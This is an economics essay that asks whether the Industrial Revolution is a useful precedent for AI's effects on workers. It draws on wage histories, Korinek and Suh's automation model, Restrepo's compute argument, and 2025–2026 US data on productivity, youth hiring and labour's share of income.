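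In *Marx on AI*, the economics writer Chris Dillow (2026) objects to the idea that "we" can choose how to use technology. He argues that capitalists make these choices in their own interests, and sometimes adopt machines to weaken workers even when the machines are expensive. Dillow is criticising other writers, among them the journalist Sarah O'Connor, but if he is right, capitalists also have little reason to pick the tools that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer.

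Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that laws and unions change what is profitable. The British record gives this reply only limited support. The railways, their main example of a technology that created work, began to spread in the 1830s, before most of the reforms that gave workers more power. Investors built the railways because they expected a profit, so Britain may simply have been lucky that the next inventions created work.

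### Whether the Industrial Revolution is a useful precedent

Crafts thinks that economists who want an example of labour-saving technology sharply reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere". He reasons that such a precedent would need rapid technical progress and a large, lasting fall in the labour share, and that Britain had neither. This is a strong objection to using Britain's national income figures to forecast the effects of AI, but it doesn't extend to particular trades. Crafts calls the effect of machines on some workers "devastating" and notes that hand-loom weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell to 75 by 1830.

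Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, regard the Industrial Revolution as perhaps the only precedent for the displacement that some people expect from AI. They complain that debates about the future of work "invoke simplistic histories", and argue that only history can show how a technology affects workers over several generations. Their view is compatible with Crafts's, because labour's share of income can hold steady while hundreds of thousands of women lose spinning work.

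Schneider and Vipond also warn against relying on the recent past. They write that an economist in 1750 with excellent data and modern statistical methods could not have foreseen the next hundred years. This is a good reason to study larger upheavals, but it also limits what we can learn from them. If AI differs from steam and spinning machines as much as they differed from what came before, even perfect knowledge of 1750 to 1850 might not help much to predict AI's effects.

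O'Connor doubts that wage statistics are the right place to look for lessons. In the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, published in June 2026, she calls the data patchy and unreliable. She adds that Britain then had no universal suffrage, legal trade unions or modern welfare state, so there is little reason to expect wages to behave the same way now. Above all, she agrees with Thompson that people fought over matters that wages don't measure, such as health, security and independence. She sees similar concerns today in disputes over chatbots and child safety, and in an Anthropic survey of 80,000 users, who worried about losing their autonomy and mental abilities as well as their jobs.

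Her point about the data is only partly right. The estimates differ on many points, but all of them, even Clark's, rule out fast growth in real wages. Her point about institutions is stronger, but it also applies to other kinds of historical evidence, including Schneider's work on hand spinners, which she uses as a lesson about who loses. Those women also lived without a vote or a welfare state.

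O'Connor repeats the economist Martha Gimbel's suggestion that people read novels of the time, such as Charlotte Brontë's *Shirley* and Elizabeth Gaskell's *North and South*. Novels can convey things that a wage series can't, but neither writer had worked in a mill, and Brontë published *Shirley* in 1849, almost forty years after the Luddite attacks it describes.

The economist Anton Korinek rejects the precedent because he expects a worse outcome for workers. If developers succeed in building AI with general human abilities, he says, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" that eventually rewards workers (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). His prediction depends on what AI will be able to do, so evidence from the Industrial Revolution cannot confirm or refute it.

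### Who was alive to benefit

Several of these writers agree more than they seem to. Pethokoukis and Frey both accept Schlott's claim that technology made later generations richer. Atkinson and Acemoglu disagree sharply about capitalism, but Atkinson's source supports Acemoglu's claim that average real wages rose little before the 1830s. The remaining dispute is mostly about what caused the delay in wage growth and whether a government could have shortened it.

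The delay in wage growth looks longer when measured against a working life than against a century. On Crafts's figures, a worker who started at 15 in 1780 and earned the average wage throughout was earning only 6 percent more in real terms by 1820, at 55. One who started at 15 in 1830 was earning 35 percent more by 1860, at 45. Mokyr and colleagues are far more optimistic about machines than Acemoglu and Johnson, who quote them as accepting that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect higher productivity.

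Workers had gained by 1860, but those who died in 1830 did not share in those gains. Similarly, a forecast of great long-run benefits from AI, even if correct, does not settle what will happen to people in the next twenty years. Evidence of harm to those people also does not show that a country should block the technology, since their grandchildren might lose a great deal if it did. In 1821 Ricardo accepted that machines could hurt workers but still opposed discouraging their use.

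## Which conditions of the Industrial Revolution hold for AI

British workers gained slowly before the 1840s mainly because technology took decades to spread while the population grew quickly and food stayed expensive. Most workers also had little power to demand more. Some of these conditions hold for AI and others clearly do not. Most of the evidence on AI from 2025 and 2026 comes from the United States.

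### Speed

AI is spreading much faster than steam did. Three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 18 percent of American firms used AI, and about 41 percent of people in a household survey used generative AI for work, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026). But *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a survey of American executives, found that adoption was "widespread but shallow" and that measured productivity gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

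American output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, according to the think tank EIG. It grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Economists disagree about whether AI caused any of the improvement. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, calls the signs of gains from AI "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the pickup mostly to changes that began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the pickup disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. But the economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks revised figures published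 by March 2026 do show some gains from AI.

Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July 2026 that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Steam took thirty years, from 1800 to 1830, to add about as much. He thinks most firms barely use AI, some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use it, and perhaps a tenth have made large gains.

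Faster change could both help and hurt workers. If AI raises productivity within ten or twenty years, workers might not have to wait a lifetime for higher pay. But older English bootmakers mostly kept their trade because it shrank over half a century, and workers whose jobs AI can do may not have that long.

### Work left for people

The machines of 1800 could spin, weave or thresh, but people still did nearly everything else. AI can do a much wider range of work. The leading systems of 2026 write and test software, often finishing jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They also draft contracts, answer customers' questions and do scientific research. Carollo and colleagues give the example of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow, which OpenAI's AI agents solved in September 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Physical work is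 harder to automate, because even walking over uneven ground takes a great deal of computing.

How much work remains for people matters because automation can raise wages for a long time and then lower them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show this in a model of an economy that needs many different tasks. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can do. In the model, machines can do a share f of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. For one plausible value of how easily more of one task can make up for less of another (an elasticity of substitution of one half), output Y and the wage w are:

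Y = 1 ÷ (f² ÷ K + (1 − f)² ÷ L)

w = ((1 − f) × Y ÷ L)²

K is capital and L is the number of workers. The formulas apply until machines can do a share K ÷ (K + L) of all tasks. Above that share, people and machines compete directly, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. The table uses an invented economy with four units of capital per worker.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
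|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 97% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first, machines make the automated tasks cheap and plentiful and the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later, workers crowd into the few tasks left, and wages fall even though output is still rising. The fall can come late and suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and tasks that substitute for one another less easily, wages rise until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising as automation nears completion.

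More capital can delay or prevent the fall in wages. If capital in the invented economy doubled while automation rose from 60 to 70 percent, the wage would rise to 3.9 instead of falling to 2.0. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulation of an economy that automates 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, capital keeps up, and wages and output both grow by about 2 percent a year. When they simulate machines taking over every task within twenty years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. If AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of tasks it can't do, wages collapse, then start to recover after about nine years.

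These dates are only illustrations, because nobody knows what share of tasks machines can already do. Korinek and Suh start at 61 percent because that reproduces a realistic labour share. Their main simulations also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up invention, and they find that faster invention would raise wages as well as profits. New kinds of work, which Acemoglu and Johnson consider very important, make less difference in this model than one might expect, because Korinek and Suh treat a new job as a new combination of old basic tasks. An AI that can do the basic tasks can therefore do the new job too.

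Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that once AGI exists and computing power keeps growing, a worker's pay would settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Suppose a unit of computing power produces £1,000 a year and replacing a worker takes 50 units. An employer would then pay the worker up to £50,000 a year. If an economy has 5,000 units of computing power and 100 workers who each earn that maximum, the workers get half of all income. If computing power grows to 495,000 units, they still earn £50,000 each, but their share of income falls to 1 percent.

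Restrepo also argues that total wages could not end up lower than they were before AI. If they did, a group of workers could set up their own economy without it and earn what they used to. The final wage in the table is consistent with this, since it equals the wage before automation, but it is also about 60 percent below the peak. Workers today have already gained a great deal from earlier machines, so a floor set by an economy without machines would protect them little. The argument also assumes that the separate economy could get the land and energy it needed, and Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if AI competes for these.

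### A scarce machine or a growing workforce

In Robert Allen's explanation of "Engels' pause", new technology made capital scarce, so profits rose and wages stagnated until investment caught up. AI currently needs enormous amounts of capital. Furman puts spending on American data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, which is larger relative to the economy than the American railway boom was.

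Some evidence suggests that the AI boom is crowding out other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and spending on building factories fell 22 percent in a year. Furman explains that the boom raises demand in an economy with few idle workers, so interest rates rise and other projects become harder to finance. Other causes, such as tariffs, may also have contributed. If the rest of the economy gets less new equipment, its workers' wages are likely to grow more slowly, as in Allen's model.

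AI can also act like a sudden increase in the number of workers, because a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, so the same chips could do about three times as much work of a given quality. Britain's population grew by at most about 1.5 percent a year during the Industrial Revolution, and that was enough to hold wages down.

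The better comparison depends on how scarce computing power is. Restrepo puts the capacity of existing computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of a human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so all those computers together matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This is a very rough guide, since the estimate dates from 2023 and an AI system may need less computing power than a brain to do the same job. But rising prices for memory chips also suggest that computing power is still scarce.

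Scarce computing power protects workers to some extent in Restrepo's model. Firms automate each kind of work gradually, people move to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. When computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly replace people and cut their pay. So cheaper chips would speed up growth but could make the change harder for workers.

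Population growth around 1800 hurt British wages largely by making land and food scarce. AI systems don't need food, which favours workers, but they do need electricity and minerals, which could become a similar bottleneck. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow.

### What workers buy

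Cheap cloth did little for British workers who spent most of their pay on food. The same may happen with AI, because it mainly lowers the cost of services such as software, legal drafting and customer service, while American households spend about a third of their money on housing. If AI halves the price of services that make up a tenth of a family's budget, the family's living costs fall by 5 percent. But if housing also becomes 10 percent more expensive, that adds back 3.3 percent, leaving a net saving of only 1.7 percent.

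So far AI seems to have pushed prices up. Carollo and colleagues find that memory chips and software have risen in price enough to raise overall inflation. Higher interest rates also discourage house building. These effects come from the investment boom and may not last.

The outlook would be better if AI made medicine, education and eventually construction much cheaper, since families spend heavily on all three. Early evidence from medicine shows modest gains. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from a Stanford research institute, reports that AI tools for writing medical notes save doctors only a little time, and that doctors have to check the notes for mistakes.

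### Votes, unions and welfare states

The clearest difference from 1800 is that workers in rich democracies today can vote, join unions and leave a job without risking prison, and most can claim some support if they lose their job. Governments could use taxes to share the gains from AI long before those gains reached wages, a policy that no British government of the 1820s would have considered.

The difference is smaller for union membership. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union, a share between Britain's in 1888 and in 1900. Phillips (2026) writes in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that labour's bargaining position has worsened markedly in the last five years.

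Advanced AI could also weaken unions further. The Newcastle engineers won their nine-hour day in 1871 because employers badly needed them. Restrepo points out that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". A strike would then achieve little. Workers would still have the vote, and Restrepo suggests that governments could pay everyone an income or treat computing power as a public resource. Korinek and Suh find that governments could keep wages up by slowing automation or by reserving some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people, though slowing automation would sacrifice a growing share of output. All these policies would make workers' incomes depend more on politics and less on how much employers need them.

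### What has happened to jobs

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It compares occupations that AI could affect a lot, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. The August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. More experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

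The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for remote work and rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They describe the results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. They also find no sign of widespread job losses.

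Unemployment figures show no clear effect either. SIEPR's brief divides workers in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, into five groups by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. This does not contradict the payroll study, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never been hired does not count as an unemployed programmer.

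Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey up to August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, because graduates' unemployment always rises when they leave college. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant increase in unemployment, even when they counted people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

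This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate jobs in 2026, but weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because the survey includes few recent graduates in any one month. The survey would also count a graduate who wanted to write software but works in a café as employed. The payroll study could detect that kind of loss, which may be why their results differ.

The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline in hiring. Other researchers cited by SIEPR found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, after interest rates rose but before ChatGPT existed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for causes like interest rates, the decline for young workers became noticeable only in 2024. AI was much better and more widely used by then, so it is a more plausible cause of the later decline than of the earlier one.

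Studies of firms mostly find little change in jobs or pay. In American census data, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. A large Danish study found that workers who used AI spent their time differently but had the same jobs, hours and earnings. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, found that employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI, but that may only be because growing firms are more likely to buy AI.

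Brookings reviewed this research and found the evidence inconclusive, partly because researchers disagree about which occupations are most exposed to AI. It also found that the mix of occupations has recently changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996, but more slowly than in the 1940s and 1950s. However, results up to the summer of 2026 provide little evidence about the effects of systems that firms have only just begun to use.

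If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, young Americans are somewhere between the bootmakers and the hand-loom weavers. As in bootmaking, older workers are keeping their jobs while fewer young people enter the trade. How much this harms young people depends on what other work they can find. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, although Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise that summer compared with earlier summers.

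### Pay and the labour share

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have cut hiring in exposed occupations without cutting base pay. Employers today rarely lower current employees' salaries, whereas merchants could cut a weaver's piece rate from one week to the next. Harm from AI is therefore likely to appear in employment before it does in wages.

The share of income going to American workers was at a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income, fell to 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That would make 2026 the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

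Most of this decline happened before generative AI. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr, quoted in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), dates the start of the fall to 2001. In the series Phillips uses, labor's share was 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. So at least nine of the thirteen points lost since 1960 were lost more than a decade before ChatGPT was released.

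AI may now be adding to the decline in labour's share. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in that quarter, while labour costs per unit of output fell by 0.7 percent, so hourly pay rose by about 2.9 percent before inflation. Since inflation was above the Federal Reserve's target of 2 percent, real hourly pay probably grew by less than 1 percent, far more slowly than output per hour. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but several years of such figures would mean a large fall in labour's share, which Britain probably did not have between 1800 and 1840.
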